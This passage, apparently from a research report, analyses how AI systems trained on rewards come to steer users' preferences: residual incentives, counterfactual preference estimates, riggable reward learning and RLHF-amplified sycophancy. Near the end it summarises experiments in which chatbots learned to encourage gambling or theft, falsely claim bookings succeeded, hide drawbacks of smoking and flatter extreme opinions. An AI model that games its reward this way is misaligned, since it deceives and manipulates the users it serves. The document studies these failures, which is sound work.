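Xu argues the reverse for systems with pass-or-fail rewards. A mathematics problem can have many correct answers, which all earn the same reward, so many actions share the highest value. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about open-ended requests. For example, a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 has several equally good answers. But one popular reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an answer, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah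 −19.3, although both won titles that year. It even scored Farah below Jack Sock, who did not win.

So options can have the same true task value but different scores, and a tiny residual incentive can then decide between them. This answers part of the objection, because it means that the rarity of tied scores does not protect the user.

The rest of the objection is right about near-ties. Suppose a recommender makes many choices, each between an influencing post and a harmless one, with a task margin that varies from choice to choice. A residual incentive δ flips only the choices whose margin is below δ. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 clicks, a residual incentive of 0.01 flips about 3% of the choices, and one of 0.001 flips about 0.3%. Although each flip is complete, the number of flips falls in proportion to the error, so improving the correction is worth the effort.

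When a fixed share of the choices have a margin of exactly zero, any positive residual incentive decides all of them, and making it smaller does not help until it reaches zero. This is likely when the AI can vary its influence without changing anything else the score counts, as with the two captions. An assistant that can word the same advice in several equally acceptable ways is also in this position. When options that differ in influence also differ in other ways, as with cats and pandas, the fragility depends on the size of the residual incentive.

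A large catalogue makes near-ties more common. Suppose the recommender has 50 influencing posts to choose from, and their margins are independent and spread as before. The chance that at least one lies within 0.01 clicks of the best harmless post is about 82%, compared with 3% for a single post. With a residual incentive of 0.001 it is still about 15%. A designer who checks the margin on a few typical alternatives will therefore overestimate how much error the system can take. (Errors that vary at random between options add to this, since the agent selects the options with the most flattering errors.)

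Viswanathan and colleagues prove a result that fits the margin rule. In their model, answers fall into classes of equal quality, and the reward model adds noise to each answer's score. If the noise is always less than half the gap between neighbouring classes, a better answer never scores below a worse one. Within a class, the order depends only on the noise, which a model in training can learn to exploit. A reward model can therefore rank every better answer above every worse one and still give the AI a reason to prefer one of two equally good answers.

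### What experiments have tested

Some training experiments show that a small term in the reward can control behaviour that the main reward does not determine. Xu discusses one by Aggarwal and Welleck, who trained a model to solve mathematics problems at a length given in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point, and each token above or below the requested length subtracted 0.0003. Missing the target by 100 tokens lost the model just 0.03 points, but it still learned to match the length without losing accuracy. The designers intended this result, but an unintended residual incentive of the same size would give training the same kind of signal.

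Viswanathan and colleagues trained models on a reward for following instructions mixed with a spurious reward for style. The models used the style heavily and got worse at following instructions. The style reward did more than break ties, so its effect was larger than the task margin on at least some answers.

Xu also ran a direct test with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Xu trained two versions on the same data with the same reward models, except for a slight change to the safety reward model. The two versions scored very differently on safety and human-values benchmarks. Xu takes this as strong evidence that small changes in reward can shift the policy, but the evidence is weaker than that. Xu doesn't report the size of the change, which may have been large enough to make the shift unsurprising. The test also compares only one training run of each version, and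 runs can differ by chance.

None of these experiments involves influence on users' preferences. The closest experiment that does is in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which trains recommenders on simulated users and penalises them for shifting preferences. The penalty relies on learned estimates of users' preferences and how they would change, which the paper checks against an oracle that knows the simulated users' true dynamics. Penalised training kept preferences closer to where they began and to where they would have drifted naturally. A correction built on imperfect estimates can therefore reduce steering in a simulation, but the paper does not test how steering grows as the estimates get worse.

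No published experiment appears to have added errors of known size to a correction and measured the resulting influence. Simulated users would make such an experiment fairly easy to run. If the derivation is right, a strongly optimised recommender's behaviour should change little as the leak grows, then switch abruptly near the predicted threshold, while the behaviour of one trained with a large β should change gradually.

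## Estimating what the user would have preferred without the AI

Someone who clicks five panda posts in a row on Holtman's recommender may have changed their mind about pandas or may have always loved them, and nobody can tell which from the click logs. Suppose that 40% of users have always loved pandas and click every panda post, while the other 60% never click one. Five panda posts then get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 clicks per visit, and 60% of visits end without a click. Holtman's users, who all start with a 40% chance of clicking and change after the first click, produce exactly the same logs. (This comparison is new.) A correction for the recommender's influence should leave the score at 2.0 if tastes were fixed, since the recommender influenced nobody, but cut it to 0.66 if clicking changed them.

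The designer could test this on people who left after the first panda and came back another day. If their tastes were fixed, they would never click a panda, whereas Holtman's users would click 40% of the time. But the test works only if seeing a panda without clicking it doesn't change the user's taste, which the designer also has to assume. Estimating counterfactual preferences always requires an assumption like this, because no one can observe what a user who has met the AI would have preferred without it.

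### What stands in for observation

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the usual assumptions for data in which people compare two answers from a language model. They suppose that each person has a preference for every comparison they might have seen, although the data contain only their answers to the comparisons they did see. Three assumptions are enough to recover the average of the missing answers:

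- Consistency: the recorded answer is the one the person would give to that comparison.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing hidden affects both what people see and what they prefer.
- Positivity: every comparison had some chance of being shown.

Let L be 1 if the person prefers answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x, and 0 otherwise. Under the three assumptions,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | x, y, y′].

The left side is the average preference if everyone had seen this comparison. The right side is the average among the people who actually saw it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the two differ when people write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A model trained on their ratings would overestimate how much everyone else likes jargon.

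A recommender's designer can meet the last two assumptions by randomly assigning some users to a default recommender and keeping the main system away from them. The average taste of this group then estimates the average taste everyone else would have had under the default, provided that influenced users don't pass their new tastes on to the group. A correction built on this estimate would be free of the main system's influence, but it would recommend the same things to everybody because the estimate is only an average, not each user's taste.

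### Why experiments are not enough over several steps

A randomized experiment shows what happens to each person under only one of the two policies. The path-specific objective requires information about both for the same person, because it scores an action using the preferences the person would have had under the default, with everything else as it would be after the action. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a result from *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) about when experiments can measure the part of an effect that passes through some causal paths and not others.

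Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, a harsh AIDS drug. It can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and the drug, the pneumonia and the antibiotics all affect survival. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The calculation has to use the pneumonia a patient would have with AZT for its effect on survival, and the pneumonia the same patient would have without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. No experiment can observe the same patient with and without AZT at once. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a "recanting witness" because it may have different values on different causal paths, like a witness who changes their story.

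They prove that no experiment can measure an effect along chosen paths from X to Y if some variable W lies on a chosen path from X and has both a chosen path and an excluded path to Y. If the variables share no hidden causes, this is the only obstacle. It doesn't arise for AZT's other side effect, severe headaches, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers that patients take for them.

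With a single step, there is no such W, and a designer can cut the arrow that leaves the decision directly, but over several steps there usually is one. Farquhar and colleagues identify it as the part of the world outside the user's preferences just after the first action. In a recommender, this might be whether the user is still on the site. A user who stays can click later posts, and those clicks should count, but the user also sees posts that change their taste, and that effect should be excluded.

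This new example turns the two small models in Avin and colleagues' proof into a recommender. Each user sees either a cat or a panda first and then stays or leaves.

| Stays after a cat | Stays after a panda | Share of users in population A | Share of users in population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/3 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of users stay after a cat and one third stay after a panda, so no experiment can distinguish the populations. Suppose the cat is the default, and users who stay come to like the next post and click it. The path-specific score for opening with a panda counts a click when the user stays after the panda and has the taste they would have had after the cat. Only users who would stay in both situations meet these conditions, so the score is 0 in population A and 1/3 of a click in population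 B.

The experiments do limit the score to between 0 and 1/3. To get a single number, the designer has to assume how the two outcomes are related. If they are independent, the score is 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9. Farquhar and colleagues mention that assuming independence between counterfactuals would identify the effect, and that milder assumptions could give bounds on it. Avin and colleagues note that linear models also avoid the problem.

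A wrong assumption here does not give the AI an incentive to change the user's taste, because the score still takes that taste from the default. But it affects some actions more than others. Opening with a cat is the default, so its score needs no mixing of situations, while the panda's score can be wrong by up to a third of a click. An error that large would have been enough to reverse the choice between cats and pandas in Holtman's original example, where the task margin was 0.309.

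In a simulation, the designer can run the same artificial user twice with the same random numbers, once with a cat and once with a panda, and observe both outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues computed counterfactual preferences this way in their simulated recommender, and it added less than 15% to the training time. But a designer could build one simulator to match population A and another to match population B, and both would agree with every experiment on real users. The result therefore depends on which population the simulator's code assumes, and running the simulator cannot show that this assumption is true.

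### How the AI's actions get into the estimate

The examples of corrections showed that an estimate of the user's original taste can be quite wrong without giving the AI an incentive to steer the user, as long as the AI's actions don't change the estimate. But in practice the estimate relies on data from users the AI has already been influencing.

Holtman thinks that an accurate model of one user's original opinions would be very difficult to build from that user's past clicks alone. The error could be large in his own example, where a visit that opens with a panda contains one post 60% of the time and five posts 40% of the time, for an average of 2.6 posts and 2.0 clicks. A model that assumes fixed tastes and divides clicks by posts puts the chance of clicking a panda at 77%. That is about 62% of the way from the original 40% to the changed 100%, a leak well past the 38% at which pandas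 overtake cats. If the recommender plans one visit at a time, the 77% is a bad estimate, but the recommender has no incentive to raise it. If it plans over many visits and updates the estimate between them, it gains by showing pandas now.

Carey and colleagues suggested two ways round this. The prediction model could assume that posts don't affect each other, or it could learn from data in which each user sees only one post. Holtman replies that the independence assumption is false in practice, but that learning from one post per user would work. In the panda example it would recover the correct 40%. But it would leave very little data, and Holtman expects much worse recommendations as a result, whether measured by profit or by users' satisfaction. Estimating a 40% click rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,400 users, and their data can't be used to estimate the rate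 for any other kind of post. The estimate is also only an average over those users. Learning anything about an individual's taste would require a second post, and the first may already have changed that taste.

Real recommenders often have little data on each user, so they pool users, for example by sorting them into interest groups. Holtman notes that this blurs the line between opinions before and after the posts. Suppose a group's members all started with a 40% chance of clicking a panda, and the posts have since led a third of them to click every time. The group average is now 60%. A designer who uses that average as a new member's original taste includes a third of the change in the estimate, even though that member hasn't seen any posts. The estimate can also absorb the posts' influence if the system re-sorts people as they click, because a user who has come to like pandas moves into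 a group of panda lovers and is assigned its average. Fixing each user's group on arrival would stop the re-sorting but not the drift in the group's average.

The default policy also influences users' tastes, but this creates no incentive to steer users if the default stays the same whatever the main system does. Farquhar and colleagues add that the substituted preferences must also not depend on the policy being trained, because otherwise the standard proofs that training converges no longer apply. A default that the company tunes to match its current recommender would break this condition.

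Hidden variables distort the estimate because recommenders choose what to show. Users who have seen many panda posts are mostly those the system expected to like pandas. A model that compares them with other users may attribute to the posts a taste that these users already had, so the compensation subtracts too much. It may also mistake a preference that the posts caused for original taste, so the compensation subtracts too little.

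*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) addresses part of this problem by training a recommender to rely on relationships that stay stable when conditions change. One of its tests concerns exposure, since users see only a few items and their missing ratings are therefore not missing at random. On a synthetic, fully exposed version of Book-Crossing, a dataset of book ratings, the method beat its competitors by 8.47% to 23.33%. This is evidence that causal methods can recover preferences for items people never saw, but the test does not measure whether they can recover preferences that people no longer have.

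### When two things change together

Armstrong and Gorman criticise the remedy using the example of a mobile game that chooses each new player's opponent to sell more expensive items. The player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, concludes that the weapon caused the loss, and buys it. The designer tries to prevent this by scoring the choice of opponent using the player's original ranking of the items.

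The first version of the game offers a longsword and a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better, as the player knows at the start. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, but losing to the flashy one also makes the player overrate it. Once the original ranking is restored, the AI predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent it chooses. The correction therefore works, because the AI has no reason to choose the opponent with the flashy sword.

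They then replace the flashy sword with an equally good but expensive mace. A player who loses to the mace now comes to overrate maces and also starts to learn how to use one. The AI sees two kinds of player:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Original | Longsword |
| Mace | Maces | Favours the mace | Mace |

The correction depends on predicting what a player would buy after losing to the mace if they knew about maces but still had the original ranking. No such player appears in the data. The AI might have learned that purchases follow the ranking, in which case it predicts a longsword and the correction works. It could equally have learned that purchases follow knowledge, since both rules fit everything it has seen. In that case it predicts a mace, and the correction has no effect.

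Some learning methods would split the credit between two predictors that always move together. Ridge regression, a common way of fitting a line that discourages large weights, gives them equal weight. Suppose the longsword costs $5 and the mace $20. The corrected score for the mace opponent is $12.50, halfway between the two prices, and the AI still prefers that opponent. The two opponents don't differ in any other way that affects the score, so there is no task margin, and even a small share of credit for knowledge would decide the choice.

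Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the same difficulty as a failure of positivity. If two features are perfectly correlated, no amount of data can separate their effects. Strong correlation still greatly increases the data needed. In an ordinary regression, two predictors with a correlation of 0.99 require about 50 times as much data as uncorrelated ones for the same precision.

More data brings another problem, because the few players who fit the description are unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger, and so keeps the original ranking, but buys the mace for its looks. An AI that learns from this artist will treat every player as if they shared the artist's motives. Armstrong and Gorman conclude that when the protected variable is correlated with something the objective still counts, the correction will generally leave some manipulation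 in place, make the AI unpredictable, or both.

Everitt replied that an AI without a control incentive may still influence the variable as a side effect, especially when the variable is correlated with its utility. Armstrong answered that the problem was worse than a side effect, since the AI can learn to act as though it were manipulating the ranking on purpose. Armstrong seems to be right about this. Under the rule based on knowledge, the AI picks the same opponents as it did before the correction, so the player is affected in the same way even though the diagram has no path through the ranking.

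Holtman found it unclear what harm the example was meant to show. The AI is supposed to maximise purchases, so it isn't clear whether the objection is to that goal or only to changing the ranking as a means. Holtman's remedy is to hold both the player's knowledge and the ranking at their original values. This partly solves the problem of improbable worlds, because a player with the original knowledge and ranking is one who hasn't played yet, and the game has plenty of those. But other variables may need to be held fixed too. Each one the designer fixes makes the AI worse at raising purchases, and Holtman remarks that a designer who fixes enough of them might as well pick opponents at random.

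Armstrong and Gorman point instead to Armstrong's original indifference method, which bases the counterfactual on a random future event. This avoids the problem because nothing the AI does now is correlated with that event. But a user's taste is not a random future event, and it is correlated with almost everything else about the user.

### A recommender trained on estimated preferences

Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell implemented every step from click data to a trained recommender in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated the users, so estimates of the users' preferences can be checked against the true ones.

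A user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and so is each item. The value of an item is higher the closer the two directions are. At each step the recommender offers a slate, meaning a mix of items, and the user picks one with probability

P(x | s, u) ∝ P(s = x) × exp(β x·u),

where u is the user's preferences, P(s = x) is the share of item x in the slate s, and β measures how predictably the user chooses. Users then shift towards preferences that they expect the coming slates to satisfy, and they expect those slates to resemble the current one. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable in two regions of the circle, at 80° and especially at 270°. Users started near 130°. A recommender that planned ahead could earn more by moving them to 270°, and when trained without a penalty it did so. With random slates, they drifted mostly towards 80°.

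The learned model of users was trained only on slates and choices, from 10,000 sequences of ten steps each. It predicted the next choice by estimating the user's preferences, which the formula above turned into choice probabilities. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows this formula. They consider an assumption like this almost unavoidable, because different preferences can produce the same choices. The model still performed well with a moderately wrong formula, but larger errors in the formula made it worse. Designers could notice this in practice, because the errors also showed up in the model's predictions of choices.

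To estimate counterfactual preferences, one network first estimates a user's initial preferences from the slates they saw and the choices they made. A second network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a safe policy. Ideally, that policy would let users see all available content and choose freely, but nobody has data on such users, so Carroll and colleagues use random slates instead. The training data contain no true counterfactuals, so the second network learns by reconstructing users' actual behaviour from their estimated initial preferences. When tested against simulated users' true preferences over time under random slates, it did somewhat worse than the networks for the easier tasks. The first network recovers only the user's initial preferences, not the rest of their state of mind. Its estimate could also reflect the AI's influence, because it relies on clicks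 made after that influence began.

The recommender then trains on the equally weighted sum of three terms: the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences, under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have had with random slates. The last two terms penalize drift from those reference preferences, but they don't make the recommender indifferent to influencing users. The first term still rewards influence. The other two use fixed preferences, but they score the items users actually pick, which depend on how the recommender has changed users' preferences.

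With access to the true dynamics, the unpenalised recommender scored 7.49 on users' current preferences, −0.08 on their initial preferences and −1.09 on the preferences they would have had under random slates. Its users were engaged by items they would not have wanted at the start. The penalised recommender scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57 respectively. Its engagement, measured by the first score, was about 30% lower, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight.

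They repeated the training in a simulation run by the learned model and also scored each recommender with that model's estimates. The totals of the three terms were as follows.

| Recommender | Dynamics used in training | True total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | True | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalised | True | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalised | Learned | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalised | Learned | 15.52 | 15.15 |

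Training on the learned dynamics lowered the penalised recommender's score only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. The estimates also ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but put the two penalised ones in the wrong order. Carroll and colleagues take the results as initial evidence that the approach could work without observing preferences directly.

In the last column, though, the learned model overrates the two recommenders that steer their users, by 2.58 and 3.81, and underrates the two that don't, by 1.18 and 0.37. As a result, it underestimates the penalised recommender's advantage by 34% to 39%. Most of this error comes from the preferences under random slates, the one term that requires a counterfactual simulation. For the unpenalised recommender trained on true dynamics, the model estimates that term at 2.05, but the true value is −1.09. So the error grows with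 the influence, and this kind of error restores an incentive to steer. The penalised recommenders still scored higher because their true advantage was so large, but an error of this size could hide a smaller advantage.

The conditions were also favourable, because half of the training data came from recommenders that showed random slates 80% of the time. The model was therefore trained on something close to the default it later had to simulate. Carroll and colleagues expect real users to have more complicated dynamics, which might take much more data, and more varied data, to learn.

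### Language models as simulated users

A language model that simulates a user might capture in more detail how preferences change. A designer could run the same simulated user through one conversation with the AI and one without it, then compare what the user wants at the end of each. Researchers have begun to measure how closely simulated users match real people, and several of the errors they found depend on what the AI does.

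*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks done with an AI agent. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and showed little realistic frustration. They gave uniformly more positive feedback than people, and agents succeeded more often with them than with real users. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), earlier comparisons also found that tests with simulated users estimate an agent's performance poorly and hide differences between demographic groups.

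Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, shows that how much too agreeable simulated users are depends on what the AI does, so the error does not cancel when comparing two actions. The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, a simulator received everything said so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

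The simulated messages were 0.09 points too keen for customers who eventually bought and 0.40 points too keen for those who did not. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of messages, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5%. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers weighed up the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth of its previous size, but hardly changed the difference in error between buyers and non-buyers, because the simulator now made some of the buyers too reluctant.

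Chen's study covers one company, and its measurements depend on a language model's reading of each message, although a judge from a different model family gave a similar result. If the finding holds more widely, a compensation that estimated the effect of a pitch on simulated customers and subtracted it from real sales would probably subtract too much, and an agent trained only on simulated customers would learn that pressure works better than it does. The study also tests only how customers respond to what the agent actually said. A correction requires data on what the same customers would have wanted if the agent had said something else, which the study does not have.

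Tests of simulators should therefore compare changes in behaviour as well as averages. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes a measure of this type for the agent's mistakes. It takes the change in users' feedback after an error, Δ, for simulated and for real users, and scores the simulator by

100 × (1 − |Δ_sim − Δ_real| / 2).

The same formula could compare how far simulated and real users' preferences move after an attempt to influence them, but a high score could hide a large error. If real users' preferences moved by 0.4 and simulated ones by 0.1, the simulator would score 85 out of 100 despite reproducing only a quarter of the change.

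## Learning a reward model from people the AI can influence

A recommender can count clicks, but an assistant that gives advice needs some other measure of how good its answers are. Developers usually train a reward model for this on people's choices between answers. The utility U(a, Z_ā) in a path-specific objective then becomes a learned function. The designer may hold the user's preferences at their counterfactual values, but the function that turns those preferences into a score comes from these choices, and the AI may have influenced the people who made them.

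### From comparisons to a reward

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If people split evenly, both answers get the same reward. If 60% prefer y, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developers then train the AI to give answers with high rewards.

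The AI can affect these ratings in two ways. An answer may persuade the rater as they read it. Or earlier conversations with the AI may have changed what the rater likes, and the next reward model is then trained on ratings that reflect that change.

In an example invented for this report, suppose an assistant can recommend either of two equally good plans, and people who have not read its advice split evenly between them. The advice for one plan is persuasive enough that 60% of raters choose that plan after reading the advice for both, so the reward model scores that advice 0.41 higher. If the reference policy gives that advice 1% of the time, training with a KL penalty β of 0.1 raises this to 37%. Leaving this influence out of the causal diagram does not remove the reward for persuasion, because the reward model has already learned from the ratings to score the more persuasive advice higher.

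### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while acting to maximise it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to follow and accepts the first answer. The child can earn a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor".

Let h be everything the agent has done and observed, and let μ be the environment, which includes what each parent would say. A learning process gives the probability P(R | h) of each reward function R after the history h. The process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ) satisfies

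P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

with the sum running over the possible environments. This means that facts about the world settle the reward function, and the agent can only discover those facts. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions do not change the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen. Otherwise it is riggable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

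Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black on the toss of a coin and earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Whether or not it switches, there is a 50% chance that the point will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the program makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

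They also trained agents on the career problem in a small grid. The father stands one square from the start and the mother two squares away on the other side, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walks to the mother and then to the banker's money, for a total of 9.5. It already knows what she will say and would get 9.9 by going straight to the money, but the learning process counts her answer only once she has given it. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids them and takes the money. Until it asks, the process treats the two careers as equally likely to be right, so the agent expects 4.9. It gets −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking.

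A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a small imbalance is enough to create this incentive. If the mother says "banker" with probability p and the father with probability q, asking her earns 9(p − q) more on average, minus 0.2 for the extra steps, which works like a task margin. The agent therefore goes to the mother once she is about 2.2 percentage points more likely than the father to say "banker".

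To repair a riggable process, Armstrong and colleagues use the same idea as the policy counterfactual for the wristband robot, with a whole reward function in place of a single event:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h),

where π is the default policy and the sum runs over histories. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function somebody would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that tells it nothing about what the person would have written. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. The repaired agent got 9.9 where the ordinary one got 9.5, and 0.9 where the ordinary one got −0.1. The comparison favours the repair, though, because it counts the mother's answer as correct by definition.

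The repair assumes that the agent knows the causal structure and the relevant probabilities, that the designer has chosen a default whose results should count, and that the agent can work out those results without observing them. For a reward model, this means predicting how people would have rated answers if the AI had never talked to them, which is difficult for the same reasons as estimating counterfactual preferences. The guarantee also depends on the agent's beliefs. If a child wrongly believes that the parents always agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable according to the child's beliefs but can still be influenced in fact.

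### Freezing the reward model or updating it

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. A developer can avoid this by collecting all the ratings before deploying the AI, training the reward model once and freezing it. Nothing the AI does later can change the reward model, although the ratings may still favour persuasive answers.

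A frozen reward model also gets worse with time. It misses changes in people's preferences that the AI didn't cause, and it can be badly wrong about answers unlike those in its data. Training often leads to such answers. Armstrong and colleagues point out that keeping people involved lets them correct the reward function when the agent discovers an exploit. Updating the model makes it more accurate about what the AI does now, but the new ratings come from people the AI has affected.

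The resulting feedback loop does not require the AI to plan ahead. Suppose an assistant uses two styles of advice equally often, and one is habit-forming. Raters who have never used the assistant choose the habit-forming style 50% of the time, and this rises in proportion to their exposure, reaching 60% for raters who have seen only that style. A reward model trained before anyone used the assistant and then frozen scores the styles equally, so the assistant keeps using each half the time. If the developer instead collects new ratings and retrains both the reward model and the assistant, with β at 0.1 and the original assistant as the reference policy, the habit-forming style rises to 88% of advice after one update, 97% after two and 98% after three.

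In this example, which is new, each round of training uses only the current reward model. An assistant that planned across updates would also have an incentive to speed the process up. Limiting how far ahead it plans removes that incentive, but the drift continues. No published experiment appears to compare how much steering frozen and updated reward models produce, so it isn't clear when an outdated model becomes the greater danger.

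### When a small average error is enough

A developer might check a reward model by its average error on comparisons it was not trained on. But that average covers the answers in the data, while training pushes the AI towards the answers with the highest scores.

Suppose all the answers to a prompt are equally good, and the reference policy gives a persuasive one 1% of the time. The reward model overrates persuasive answers by one point and is exactly right about the rest, so its average error on the reference policy's answers is 0.01. Training with β at 0.1 raises the share of persuasive answers to 99.6%. The average error on the AI's own answers is then about 1, a hundred times what the developer measured. In general, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on a share p of the answers.

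Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a related result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's belief even when it is wrong. In the notation used here, let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average for its answers that correct the user. Training increases agreement on a prompt exactly when m₁ > m₀. When optimisation is weak, this depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward, but when it is strong, a few very high rewards can outweigh the rest.

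The reversal can be sharp. Suppose a reference policy agrees half the time, correcting answers all score 0, and 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1 while the other 1% score 1. Correcting answers score higher on average, and training with β at 1 lowers agreement from 50% to 48%. With β at 0.1, training raises agreement to 99.5%. A developer who tested the reward model with β at 1 would see sycophancy fall.

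Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

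The reward model's bias can also differ from the raters' own. Let ε be the reward model's average error in predicting how often people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, and suppose all of these probabilities, true and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward model must favour agreement if the raters' average bias towards it, measured in log-odds, exceeds

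ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

The same reasoning seems to apply in reverse, so raters with no bias could still produce a reward model that favours agreement by up to this amount. With an average error of one percentage point and δ at 0.1, the limit is 0.11, which corresponds to choosing agreement 53% of the time. With δ at 0.01, the limit rises to 1.01, or 73%. So the same average error can allow much more bias when some preferences are nearly unanimous.

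*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how small errors in learning near-certain preferences can cause large errors in the preferences a model infers from them. In one example, 99% of people prefer answer A to answer C, and 98% prefer answer B to C. Nobody has compared A with B, but the Bradley-Terry model implies that 67% would prefer A. If training turns the 99% into 99.99%, the implied figure rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, but its equation gives 99.5%.) If training turns the 99% into 98.01%, the implied figure falls to 50%. The reward gap between A and B, which should be 0.7, can therefore be anything from almost zero to 5.3.

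This could easily happen with two good answers that raters have compared only with a bad one. The two good answers may be nearly tied, in which case a small residual incentive decides the AI's choice, and the reward model's estimate of the difference between them is least reliable. Xu and Kankanhalli's result is less worrying for moderate preferences. If every pair of probabilities is equally likely, their formula gives only about 7% of cases in which the implied preference changes more than twice as fast as the one it depends on. Developers can also avoid the problem by having raters compare the good answers directly.

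Shapira and colleagues propose a correction, similar to compensation, that subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. It keeps agreement at the reference policy's rate while changing the trained policy as little as possible. They did not test this exact penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

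The penalty has to match the strength of the optimisation. In the example with β at 0.1, a penalty of λ = 0.54 brings agreement back from 99.5% to 50%. If the developer then halves β to 0.05 without changing the penalty, agreement rises to 99%. The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

### What training on users' feedback has found

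None of the systems in the following experiments and incident had an indifference correction. These cases show that systems learn to influence or please people when training rewards it and nothing removes that reward, but they cannot show that a correction failed.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, safety-trained model. A language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers used the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. There was no separate reward model to introduce errors of its own, so the results reflect flaws in the feedback itself.

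| Environment | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which fails without the user seeing the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
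| Political questions | A question that reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The action-advice environment comes closest to preference influence. Simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the chatbot gained by changing their decisions. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic. In the other environments, the chatbot mostly flattered or deceived users. Williams and colleagues call the general behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned feedback gaming. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes it worse.

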